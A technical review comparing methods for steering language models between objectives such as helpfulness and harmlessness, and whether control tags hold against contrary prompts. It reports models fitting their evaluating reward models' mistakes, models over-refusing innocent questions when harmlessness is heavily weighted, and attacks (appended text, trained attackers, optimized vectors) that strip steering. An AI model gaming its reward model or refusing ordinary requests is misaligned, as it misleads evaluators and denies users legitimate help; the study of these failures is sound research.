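Nearly all published sweeps use reward models to score outputs, often the same ones the language model was trained against. For example, in Karouzos and Aletras's rewriting task, one evaluator model judged the rewrites in both training and testing. Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and outputs that do so will also score well if the same reward model is used for testing.

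A *held-out reward model*, which developers use only for evaluation, can catch this. Lee and colleagues took the replies each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They suggest that its supervised training had fitted it to the reward models that supplied its tags. That seems plausible, since those models' scores were its only definition of the objectives.

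The new scores also revealed a fault in every method on HH-RLHF. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the held-out one penalized them. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful. A sweep over dangerous requests alone would have missed it, so the test prompts should include ordinary questions.

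A second reward model can also be wrong. It may share the first one's mistakes if their training data overlap, and when the two disagree, someone has to read the replies to find out which is right.

Changing the reward model doesn't fix problems caused by averaging the scores. A model's mean scores can look like a compromise even when none of its replies is one, as with the mixture of responses B and D in the first section. If half its replies score (2, −1) and half score (−1, 2), its means are the same as for a model whose replies all score (0.5, 0.5). The individual scores differ, with a standard deviation on each objective of 1.5 for the first model and zero for the second.

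Developers should therefore plot the scores of individual replies at each setting and report the share that meet a minimum on both objectives. They should also sample several replies for at least some prompts, because one greedy reply per prompt can't show whether the model would answer the same question in opposite ways. Reading a few dozen replies at the middle setting would also quickly reveal a mixture of opposite replies.

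The lack of human raters is harder to make up for. He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than the reward models they used, but defend the substitution on the grounds that reward models learn from human comparisons. However, a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well and still measure something other than the quality it is named after. Lee et al.'s "humor" score favours short, casual replies, so it could rise smoothly while users who wanted jokes saw no sign that the control worked.

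Human evaluations can be fairly small if they test the control directly. Raters see two replies to the same prompt from the same model, one generated with a low weight on harmlessness and one with a high weight, in random order and with the tags removed. They judge separately which reply is more harmless and which is more helpful. If they pick the high-weight reply as more harmless about half the time, they can't detect the setting's effect. With 200 independent pairs, the 95% interval around such a result is about seven percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a working control from one that has no effect, but not to rank two similar methods.

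## What comparisons on the same data show

Four studies, two from 2024 and two from 2026, train several of these methods on the same data and score them the same way. In each study, the researchers had invented one of the methods, and theirs came first on at least one main measure. Rewards-in-Context did much worse when a rival group ran it. The two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about how well a model learns to follow weights in its prompt.

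### Score tags against DPO and PPO

HelpSteer2 provides the closest test of tags against direct optimization of a reward model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 70B on about 100,000 conversations, 93% of them synthetic, and started DPO and PPO from the result. For SteerLM, they used the same conversations with score tags added. All three methods used the same reward model, trained on the HelpSteer2 data, except in the first stage of DPO, which used the human ratings directly.

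In that first stage, DPO trained on 7,221 pairs, preferring the response that people had rated more helpful. The model then wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a second stage trained on the best and worst of each ten. To rank them, Wang and colleagues used the sum

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

with weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench's prompts. PPO maximised the same sum. SteerLM 2.0 also sampled ten responses to each prompt, but it learned from all of them.

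In the table, TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks true answers over false ones, and AlpacaEval 2.0 is a win rate corrected for length. More than half of Arena Hard consists of coding problems that require a lot of knowledge.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
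| DPO, first stage | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, both stages | 8.09 | **0.633** | 29.2 | **42.5** |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | **33.2** | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | **8.28** | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 has the highest MT-Bench score, but on the other three benchmarks it scores below the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. It leads PPO by 0.15 points on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose among checkpoints, so all the MT-Bench scores are probably a little too high. On Arena Hard, the 95% intervals extend a little over two points either way, and DPO's overlaps with SteerLM 2.0's.

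PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by four points. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because HelpSteer2's prompts include too few multiple-choice questions, but the first stage of DPO used the same dataset and raised the score by three points.

They attribute SteerLM 2.0's MT-Bench result to learning from ten similar responses at once, which they say teaches the model what small differences matter when a prompt has several requirements. If so, the result comes from comparing the ten responses rather than from the tag, since GRPO also compares a group of responses and needs no tag. SteerLM 2.0 also used far more responses. It sampled 400,000 over its two rounds, while PPO ran for 64 steps with 128 responses each, or about 8,200.

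Tags helped more when the training data were uneven. SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 with the crowd-written Open Assistant conversations, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with the synthetic ones. Because SteerLM 2.0 trained on a single combination of requested scores, all of these results measure quality at one setting, where the three methods perform nearly equally well.

### Rewards-in-Context against specialists and merging

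Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and PPO specialists for five weightings, all based on Llama 2 7B. They trained on a dialogue dataset with 160,000 prompts and a summarization dataset with 14,900 posts. On 2,000 test prompts, Rewards-in-Context had the best front for all four pairs of objectives, two from each task. On dialogue, the specialists beat Rewarded Soups, as one would expect if averaging parameters reduces quality somewhat.

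Rewards-in-Context's lead on summaries may come partly from its starting point. The base model scored well on faithfulness to the original post but badly on general quality. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred summaries improved quality but reduced faithfulness, and both PPO-based methods started from that fine-tuned model. Rewards-in-Context trained on tagged responses from the outset, which Yang and colleagues suggest let it keep the base model's faithfulness. If they are right, a different starting model might help PPO too, but the comparison didn't include one.

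Rewards-in-Context is best known for its claim to reduce compute. It took 153.2 GPU hours with two online rounds, compared with 1,477.1 for the five specialists and 622.7 for the two behind Rewarded Soups. The "around 10%" in its abstract comes from the comparison with five specialists, and the percentage depends on how many specialists a developer would otherwise train. One PPO run took about 300 GPU hours, so the saving would be about half against a single specialist and about 95% against eleven.

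Yang and colleagues scored the results with the same reward models that supplied the tags. The next study shows how much this choice can matter.

### MAESTRO against five alternatives

Lee and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B, and they scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the same two reward models as Yang and colleagues. They compared MAESTRO, their weight-tag method, with Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and specialists at eleven weightings. The table gives hypervolume, with the standard deviation over five seeds. The first two columns are for BeaverTails.

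| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

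On the two dialogue pairs, MAESTRO's lead is several times the standard deviation. It also has a much higher weighted score than Bone Soups for the worst-served preference, which its adversary is meant to raise, with 0.76 against 0.41 for harmlessness and helpfulness. On summaries, its hypervolume lead is within the noise, and it ranks third on mean weighted score and fourth of five on the score for the worst-served preference.

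Lee and colleagues give no hypervolume for the specialists. On the plotted fronts, they judge that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them.

In their comparison with Bone Soups, Lee and colleagues left out that method's extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. They also set the method's mixing parameter to 0.7, because the front collapsed at the 0.6 that its inventors recommend. Both choices seem defensible, and MAESTRO still had the better front when they trained the two methods at three different learning rates.

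Rewards-in-Context did worse than Rewarded Soups on both dialogue pairs, the reverse of the 2024 result, but it still did better on summaries. The studies used different dialogue data, and different people tuned the methods. No experiment separates the effects of these two differences.

The collapse of its front under held-out reward models, described earlier, also casts doubt on the 2024 result, because that comparison used HH-RLHF for dialogue and the same reward models produced both the tags and the test scores. The 2024 ranking may still be right, since nobody rescored those responses.

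Lee and colleagues found MAESTRO's widest margin on BeaverTails, whose prompts they describe as longer than those in HH-RLHF. They suggest that a longer prompt weakens the tag's influence on the response, and that training the model against the rewards keeps the tag effective. But BeaverTails also has more harmful prompts, which could explain the margin instead. Padding the same questions to different lengths would test the effect of length directly.

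MAESTRO can also work with objectives it wasn't trained on. In the earlier test with humour, changing only the prefix produced most of a Pareto front. None of the methods that store the trade-off in separate parameters can do this without training another set.

### What the GPU hours measure

The two sets of GPU hours look very different.

| Method | Yang and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails |
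|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1,477.1 (five) | 101.94 (eleven) |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | – | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | – | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153.2 | 20.12 |
| MAESTRO | – | 8.95 |

Rewards-in-Context used a quarter as much compute as Rewarded Soups in the 2024 study and slightly more in the 2026 study. Dataset size probably explains much of the change. In both studies, the first stage of Rewards-in-Context took 20,000 training steps and each online round generated 20,000 responses, regardless of the number of prompts. A reinforcement-learning run over the whole dataset takes longer when the dataset is larger, and BeaverTails has 30,000 training prompts while HH-RLHF has about 160,000. Lee and colleagues also limited responses to 128 tokens, which reduces the compute needed to generate them.

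MAESTRO uses fewer GPU hours almost entirely because it needs fewer runs. The alternatives took 101.94 GPU hours for eleven runs and 18.53 for two, which is 9.27 per run in both cases, and MAESTRO's single run took 8.95. MAESTRO's adversary needs eight extra responses for every 64, so its run should take slightly longer than a specialist's. Differences of a few per cent therefore evidently mean little here.

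The exact match at 9.27 also suggests that these figures leave out the supervised fine-tuning that the PPO-based methods share. If each total included that time once, dividing by the number of runs would give a higher figure for two runs than for eleven. Rewards-in-Context consists mostly of supervised fine-tuning. If its 20.12 hours include all of that, the comparison counts a stage for Rewards-in-Context that it leaves out for the other methods.

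### LambdaMix on four models and three tasks

Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix, which mixes jointly trained adapters, with a wider range of methods on newer models. Their prompt-conditioned baseline trains one adapter to follow a weight tag, without an adversary. HoE, a routing method, starts from two trained specialist models and a merged version of them, then trains routers to choose among the three.

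The table gives hypervolume. "Safety" means helpfulness and harmlessness, "maths" means giving correct answers and following formatting instructions, and "rewriting" means keeping a comment's wording while hiding personal details. The last two columns show the best merging method and the better of two sets of five specialists.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | Prompt | HoE | Merged | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
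| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | **0.784** | 0.635 | 0.471 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | **0.791** | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.756 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | **0.874** | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | **0.855** | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.752 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | **0.558** | 0.451 | 0.450 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | **0.656** | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.593 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | **0.810** | 0.522 | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
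| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | **0.890** | 0.572 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | **0.429** | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | **0.446** | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.441 |

LambdaMix leads in seven of the ten rows. On Olmo, HoE scores higher than LambdaMix on safety, maths and the mean weighted score. HoE used three training stages and 96,000 sampled responses, three times as many responses as LambdaMix.

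On rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scores below HoE, merging and the specialists. A variant of LambdaMix that doesn't standardize each objective's scores within a group gets 0.438 on the 9B model and 0.455 on the 27B model, the highest results on both. The rewriting test has only 111 comments. The variant is worse than LambdaMix on safety for all four models, and on maths it is better for two and worse for two. A developer would have to try both versions on new data, because there is no rule in these results for choosing between them.

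Some of the Olmo figures are inconsistent. Karouzos and Aletras built their merged models from the two GDPO specialists trained on one objective each, so linear merging should reproduce those specialists at its two ends. On the safety task, linear merging moved helpfulness by 2.95 points with no reversals, so its two ends differed by that much. Yet the five GDPO specialists, which include the same two settings, differ in helpfulness by at most 0.53 points. The adapters or the evaluation presumably differed, and the specialists' very low hypervolume on this model needs checking.

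### Why LambdaMix beats specialists at their own setting

The results at equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B are surprising. The last column is the product of the two rescaled scores, which is the hypervolume of that setting alone.

| Model at equal weights | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Hypervolume of this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 5.586 | 8.487 | 0.787 |
| Prompt conditioning | 5.380 | 8.164 | 0.762 |
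| GDPO specialist | 5.040 | 7.747 | 0.726 |

The specialist came last on both objectives, although it was trained for exactly this balance and on as many responses as the other two. The ablation described earlier suggests that the cause was its single adapter rather than its training on a single balance. In one version, Karouzos and Aletras kept LambdaMix's two adapters but held the mixture and the reward weights at 50/50 throughout training, so it was in effect a specialist with two adapters. Its eleven test settings had a joint hypervolume of 0.820 and very narrow spans, so each setting must have reached about 0.80 alone. That is better than LambdaMix at equal weights and far better than the specialist with one adapter.

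So specialization helps at the balance it targets, and much of LambdaMix's lead seems to come from its adapters. LambdaMix has twice as many trainable parameters as a single-adapter model. Starting values may also matter. In LambdaMix, the entries of each A matrix start between about −0.35 and 0.35, while a common LoRA default uses a range more than twenty times narrower for a layer with 4,096 inputs. When the values in A are smaller, the same change in B affects the model less. Karouzos and Aletras don't specify the starting values for the single-adapter specialists or the prompt-conditioned model, so this explanation is only a possibility. A specialist with two adapters, or with one adapter of twice the rank, would have made the comparison fairer.

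### Why the 2026 studies disagree about prompt conditioning

Lee and colleagues found that a weight tag could cover a wide front, but in the results from Karouzos and Aletras it barely moved Qwen3.5-9B. The spans were 0.300 for helpfulness and 0.379 for harmlessness, compared with 1.931 and 1.982 for LambdaMix. The results of the two studies agree in one respect, since on safety with the two larger Qwen models, the prompt-conditioned model had a higher hypervolume than the merged models and the specialists, much as MAESTRO did. The results also differ on maths, where prompt conditioning did worst of the methods in the table on all four models.

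The set-ups differ in many ways at once.

| Difference | MAESTRO | Prompt-conditioned baseline for LambdaMix | Has anybody tested its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning | Four newer models | Partly: spans vary between the four models |
| Reward scaling | Raw scores | Standardized within each group | Only for LambdaMix |
| Sampling of weights | Adversary, new weights for each prompt | No adversary | Only for MAESTRO |
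| Wording | Sentence and descriptions at the start | Short list of labels at the end | Only the descriptions, for MAESTRO |
| Tuning | By the method's inventors | By a rival's inventors | No |
| Amount of training | Four passes over each batch, adapter rank 64 | One pass, adapter rank 8 | No |

*Base model.* Prompt conditioning had a harmlessness span of 0.15 on Qwen3-4B, 0.38 on Qwen3.5-9B and 1.20 on Qwen3.6-27B, the last of which is fairly close to LambdaMix's 1.68. The increase fits the idea that a tag works better on a model that already follows instructions well, but the three models come from different releases and differ in more than size. Newer models in general are unlikely to explain the narrow range, because LambdaMix moved the same models much further.

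LambdaMix had wide spans on Qwen3.5-9B whether or not the reward scores were standardized. The spans were 1.93 for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness with standardized scores, and 1.55 and 2.21 without. Scaling therefore doesn't determine whether an adapter mixture can be controlled. It could still matter for a control tag, because the model has to learn what the tag means from differences in reward.

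Lee and colleagues showed that sampling weights from the wrong distribution can make a front collapse even when the rest of the set-up works. Karouzos and Aletras describe a schedule for LambdaMix that cycles through four starting vectors and uses one weighting for all 64 responses in an update. Two of the vectors put everything on one objective, and by their formula that objective already gets more than 97% of the weight after 30 of the 500 updates. Such a schedule may suit adapters, because the formula for mixing them defines every balance in between, but a model that receives its weights as text would be trained on few intermediate values. It isn't clear from their description whether the prompt-conditioned baseline used this schedule.

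MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective, while the baseline's safety prompt ends with a line that lists only the names "pku_helpfulness" and "pku_harmlessness" and their weights. Removing the descriptions narrowed MAESTRO's range at the extremes but didn't eliminate it, so brief wording alone probably doesn't explain the baseline's failure.

The rest of the prompt may matter more. The maths prompt includes a statement that the model "MUST follow" the formatting instructions, even when the tag puts all the weight on correct answers. Every prompt in the rewriting task contains a request for a "balanced operating point", even when the tag specifies something else. LambdaMix gets the same instructions, but its weights act on the parameters, so they don't conflict with other text in the prompt. Nobody has rerun these tasks with neutral instructions, so this explanation is conjecture too.

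*Tuning of other groups' methods.* Methods from other groups did badly in both studies. Panacea had the lowest hypervolume in two columns of Lee and colleagues' results and the second-lowest in the third, and it covered little range in Karouzos and Aletras's. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea and still couldn't get a competitive front. MOC, which ordered its results perfectly in its inventors' tests, had six helpfulness reversals in ten steps on Qwen3.5-9B. Karouzos and Aletras describe one shared set of training settings for their online methods, with a few method-specific values, and shared settings favour whichever method they happen to suit.

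*Amount of training.* On safety with Qwen3.5-9B, the five GDPO specialists had spans of only 0.450 and 0.633 on the two scores, although two of them had trained on a single objective. Prompt conditioning reached 67% and 60% of those spans with one model. Apart from LambdaMix, no method in that comparison moved either score by more than 0.9. The tag's narrow range is unsurprising if training separately for each objective hardly produces a wider one. More training might have widened both ranges, though extra epochs didn't spread the front when Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO.

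This can't explain the maths results, where the GDPO specialists on Qwen3.5-9B had spans of 0.247 for accuracy and 0.183 for compliance. The spans under prompt conditioning were only 0.027 (eight problems out of 300) and 0.020. The specialists learned to behave differently from one another under the same training settings, and the prompt-conditioned model didn't learn to vary its behaviour, so the tag itself failed in this task. I think the most likely reason is the fixed instruction to obey the formatting rules, though the sampling of weights could also be responsible.

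The most useful next experiment would be to train MAESTRO and LambdaMix on the same Qwen model, with neutral instructions, equal numbers of trainable parameters and a learning rate tuned separately for each method. Until then, the safety results support the fairly modest conclusion that weight tags can match or beat specialists on quality, but that the tags' range depends heavily on the set-up.

### Costs side by side

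The methods' resource requirements are easier to compare than their quality. The table uses Karouzos and Aletras's counts for Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives, where one adapter has 6.6 million parameters. They didn't train a score-tag model, so that row assumes an adapter of the same size and takes its training procedure from Rewards-in-Context. HoE would need three training stages and 19.9 million parameters. All the methods need reward scores during training, but none of those listed needs a reward model afterwards.

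| Method | Training runs | Stored adapter parameters | Added cost when generating | What an operator can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score tags | One supervised run, plus optional online rounds | 6.6 million | A few extra tokens in the prompt | The requested level of each objective, within what the data support |
| Weight tags | One (32,000 responses) | 6.6 million | From one line to about 55 words in the prompt | Any weighting, and possibly the objectives themselves |
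| Adapter mixtures | One (32,000 responses) | 13.2 million | A second adapter, or nothing if merged for a fixed balance | Any weighting |
| Merged models | Two (64,000 responses) | 13.2 million | None after merging | Any weighting, with a new merge for each |
| Specialists | Five (160,000 responses) | 33.1 million | None | A choice of five fixed weightings |

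## Whether a tag holds when the rest of the text pulls the other way

Most of the tests described so far used prompts that didn't conflict with the setting. Real prompts can contain a long document in another tone, a conversation that has drifted away from the setting, or a user's request to ignore it. A tag in the prompt is only a few tokens in the same input as all this text. Lee and colleagues suspected that a longer prompt alone weakens a tag's influence.

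### Why a tag can lose its force

To predict the next token, a language model has to work out what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If f stands for the source, the model's prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

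The sum runs over the possible sources. The last factor is the probability the model assigns to each source, and whoever writes the text controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make the model continue in that style.

The same formula applies to a control tag. Suppose a reply can be careful or unrestrained, and "Sorry" is the first word of 60% of careful replies and 2% of unrestrained ones. A tag that requests a careful reply puts the odds of getting one at 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The user then adds sentences that are each three times as likely to come before an unrestrained reply as before a careful one, so each sentence divides the odds of a careful reply by three.

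| Contrary sentences | Belief that a careful reply is due | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.03 |

The tag is still in the prompt after six sentences, but it hardly affects the reply.

The rest of the text can override a tag partly because reward models mislabel some training replies. If every reply tagged as careful really was careful, the model could in theory rely on the tag regardless of the other text. But a tag that is right 95% of the time supports odds of only 19 to 1, which strong evidence in the text can outweigh. The tag and the text also usually agree in ordinary training data, so training does little to make the model rely on the tag and includes few examples in which the two conflict.

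Supplying f separately from the text would remove the last factor in the formula. The first factor would still depend on the text, so even a model with a perfectly secure setting could respond badly to some prompts.

### Tags learned during pretraining

The tags in earlier sections were all added during fine-tuning, after the model had learned to predict text without them. Other work puts tags in the pretraining data. Most of the resulting models are small and now of historical interest, and none lets users set how much each objective counts.

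*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model. CTRL's developers began each pretraining document with a "control code", such as the domain the document came from. A user could then choose a code to get text in the matching style.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags to mark a text's quality instead of its source. They scored every sentence for toxicity with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.32 billion tokens of this text and started generation with the "good" marker. Over 4,096 samples generated without any other prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally.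 The same classifier was used to choose the markers and score the samples, so part of the gain may be specific to that classifier.

Introducing the markers later worked less well. In a parallel experiment on personal information such as email addresses, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway. Although halfway is a very late start for pretraining, it is still much earlier than fine-tuning would normally begin, since fine-tuning usually takes up a tiny share of the training tokens.

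Korbak and colleagues also tested the markers against prompts that another language model wrote to draw out offensive replies. Over ten rounds, that model built on the prompts that had worked best. The tagged model's toxicity stayed as much as ten times lower than the normal model's, but it rose from round to round with no clear plateau, so a more persistent adversary would probably have raised it further.

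Because the markers appear throughout the training text, the model also learns to write them. It could write a "bad" marker halfway through a reply and then continue with text to match. To prevent this in its toxicity tests, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets the probability of both markers to zero during generation.

Gao and colleagues used web addresses as tags, mainly to make pretraining more efficient. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name of its source before each document, and for the last 10% they used documents without tags. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the benchmark average of a normally trained one while using 33% less data. The addresses could also be used to control the model. Its accuracy on a test of common sense was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that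 of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Starting with Wikipedia's address also made generated text less toxic, but the prompt contained nothing else, so this doesn't show that the address would outweigh a hostile prompt. The final training stage without addresses was necessary. A model that had always seen addresses in training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when prompts omitted them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally. A developer who trains on tags should therefore include some untagged examples or ensure that every request has a tag.

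*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scatters a special token through the unsafe passages in the pretraining data, at 5% of positions, so that the model learns to predict it as a warning. During generation, the system keeps several partial replies and checks how likely the token is to come next in each possible continuation. It discards the half where the token is most likely and continues with the most fluent of the rest. Users can't switch this check off through the prompt, because it is part of the decoding program.

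The main test measured how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. The full method reduced the rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Rewritten data, examples of refusals and moral lessons brought it down to 20.0% without the tag, so the tag and the decoding check can explain only the remaining drop to 8.4%.

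A model trained with the warning token only during fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has to start in pretraining. But they describe that model's pretraining as "standard", so it presumably also lacked the rewritten data, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of introducing the tag later.

### A control channel that the text can't write to

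Castillo and colleagues feed the control signal to a separate network instead of putting a tag in the text. Their larger model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters in two networks of equal depth. The encoder reads only the control signal, while the decoder reads the prompt and writes the reply. Every decoder layer can use the encoder's output through cross-attention, but no information flows back, so the prompt can't change how the encoder represents a given signal.

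The signal uses a vocabulary of 844 control units. The researchers built it from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features that came from an existing Google model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers discarded features that were rare, very common or hard to interpret, grouped those with similar descriptions, and kept the groups that best covered the training text. Each unit stands for one group, which might be about database operations or place names. A smaller model, Mancelle-400M, predates the last selection step and has 2,074 units.

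Pretraining then works as follows:

1. Cut each document into segments of roughly a paragraph.
2. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, swap the continuation for one from elsewhere in the data.
3. Find out which units are active in each segment.
4. Give the encoder a sample of the active units, marked as present, and usually some inactive ones, marked as absent.
5. Train the decoder to predict the segment from the preceding text and this signal.

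The signal is useful to the decoder because it describes text the decoder hasn't seen yet. The swaps in step 2 make it more useful, since the preceding text then points to the wrong continuation and only the signal points to the right one. The units marked as absent at such a boundary are those most prominent in the original continuation compared with the new one. This regularly trains the decoder to follow the control when it conflicts with the context, which ordinary tagged data rarely does.

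The model also learns to predict the units of the next segment, and uses these predictions when nobody is steering. To steer, an operator blends them with a chosen signal, which can come from example replies with and without the desired concept or from a one-sentence description.

### How well the control persisted

The tests used 100 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and paired each with ten unrelated instructions. A typical task was to answer an everyday question while mentioning electrical circuits. A language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

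Castillo and colleagues compared their model, Mancelle-3B, with three other models given an ordinary prompt that named the concept in an instruction. They also built two stronger baselines by training Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 361,000 steered conversations as Mancelle-3B, but with the setting in the prompt. For the instruction-trained baseline, the prompt stated the concept as an instruction. For the SteerLM-style baseline, it listed up to four control units with levels from 0 to 10, much like a score tag.

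The contrary input was text added to the end of the user's instruction, meant to remove the concept without making the reply worse. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight additions for each concept and kept those that worked. In the second, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for each concept. The last two columns give the concept score after each attack and the share of the original score that remained, measured on 50 concepts.

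| Method | Concept score | Fluency | After search | After trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control channel, set from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 1.23 (92%) | 1.33 (96%) |
| Control channel, set from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 1.02 (88%) | 1.16 (98%) |
| Ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.19 | 1.57 | 0.32 (26%) | 0.27 (22%) |
| Instruction-trained baseline | 1.61 | 1.08 | 1.41 (85%) | 1.14 (69%) |
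| SteerLM-style baseline | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.92 (73%) | 1.01 (82%) |

Without an attack, ordinary prompting steers Qwen about as strongly as the control channel does and produces much more fluent replies. A single proposed addition cuts prompting's concept score in half. The attack restores the answers that Qwen would have given without steering. It doesn't work by breaking the replies, since they become more fluent as the score falls.

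The SteerLM-style baseline is about as strong as the control channel set from a description, but both attacks weaken it more. Among concepts clearly present at the start, the trained attacker removed 11 of 33 from the SteerLM-style baseline and 1 of 33 from the control channel.

The instruction-trained baseline complicates the case for a separate channel. It has the highest concept score of any method, both before and after the first attack, though the attack removes a larger share of its score. But it does worse than the control channel against the optimized attack described below and against the trained attacker, which removed 21 of the baseline's 47 clearly present concepts. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this baseline, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. That is fair, but a developer can also keep the form the same in a real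 system. On Pythia, ordinary prompting scored only 0.45 before this training, so training a model to obey a setting in the prompt already achieves a good deal, with far less effort than a new architecture would take.

A third attack replaced the added text with four vectors that the researchers optimized using the model's gradients, which an ordinary user could not do through a chat window. When set from examples, the control channel kept 81% of its score, ending at 1.06, while no baseline kept more than 0.60.

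Pythia and Mancelle-3B differ in their pretraining data and design as well as in the control channel. Mancelle-400M gives a cleaner comparison, because Castillo and colleagues also trained an ordinary decoder of nearly the same size on the same data. Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the various attacks on the prompt, and the ordinary decoder scored at most 0.83. However, they describe the two tag-trained baselines only for Pythia, so this comparison probably leaves out the strongest alternative to the control channel.

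The scores are fairly rough. The automatic judge gave the same concept rating as a human annotator 60% of the time, and two humans agreed 54% of the time. Averages over hundreds of replies are more reliable than single ratings, but small differences between methods are still weak evidence that one is better.

The concept score also rises unevenly with the channel's strength setting. It goes from 0.27 with no steering to 0.37 at a strength of 3, then to 1.31 at 6, the highest strength tested. Half the maximum strength therefore gives only about a tenth of the increase.

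More importantly, a concept such as electrical circuits isn't an objective that conflicts with another. The experiments show that a separate channel can keep a topic or style in a reply when the prompt works against it. They don't test preference weights, or whether a harmlessness setting would hold against a determined request for something dangerous. Such a request would push the model strongly towards an unrestrained reply, which a request to leave out electrical circuits doesn't do.

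### What the separate channel costs

Both models are small and weak by current standards. Mancelle-3B scores 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuned Pythia scores 38.6%, and Qwen2.5-3B scores 57%. Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle-3B's lower score than Pythia's to training it on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model the size of commercial ones.

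A developer also has to choose the control units before pretraining. The vocabulary is meant to be broad enough that existing units can be combined to express new concepts. But if an operator later needs a distinction that no combination captures, the developer has to build a new vocabulary and pretrain again, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning on a new tag.

Labelling the data also takes a lot of compute. It used 5–10% of the compute budget for Mancelle-3B, and the share was that low only because the model trained on each labelled document many times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for the model to see each document only once would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

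A prompt could in principle still manipulate the control units. The model predicts them from the text when nobody sets them, and part of that prediction is still mixed in when somebody does. The researchers expect that manipulating the prediction would require access to the model's internals, and an attacker with that access can already do worse. The optimized attack removed most of the steering when it could also write into the model's internal layers.

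### A model with no setting

Fixed-weight training uses no tag, so there is none for a user to forge or for a long document to override. As Karouzos and Aletras note, a specialist takes no preference input when it generates, and changing the balance means loading another model.

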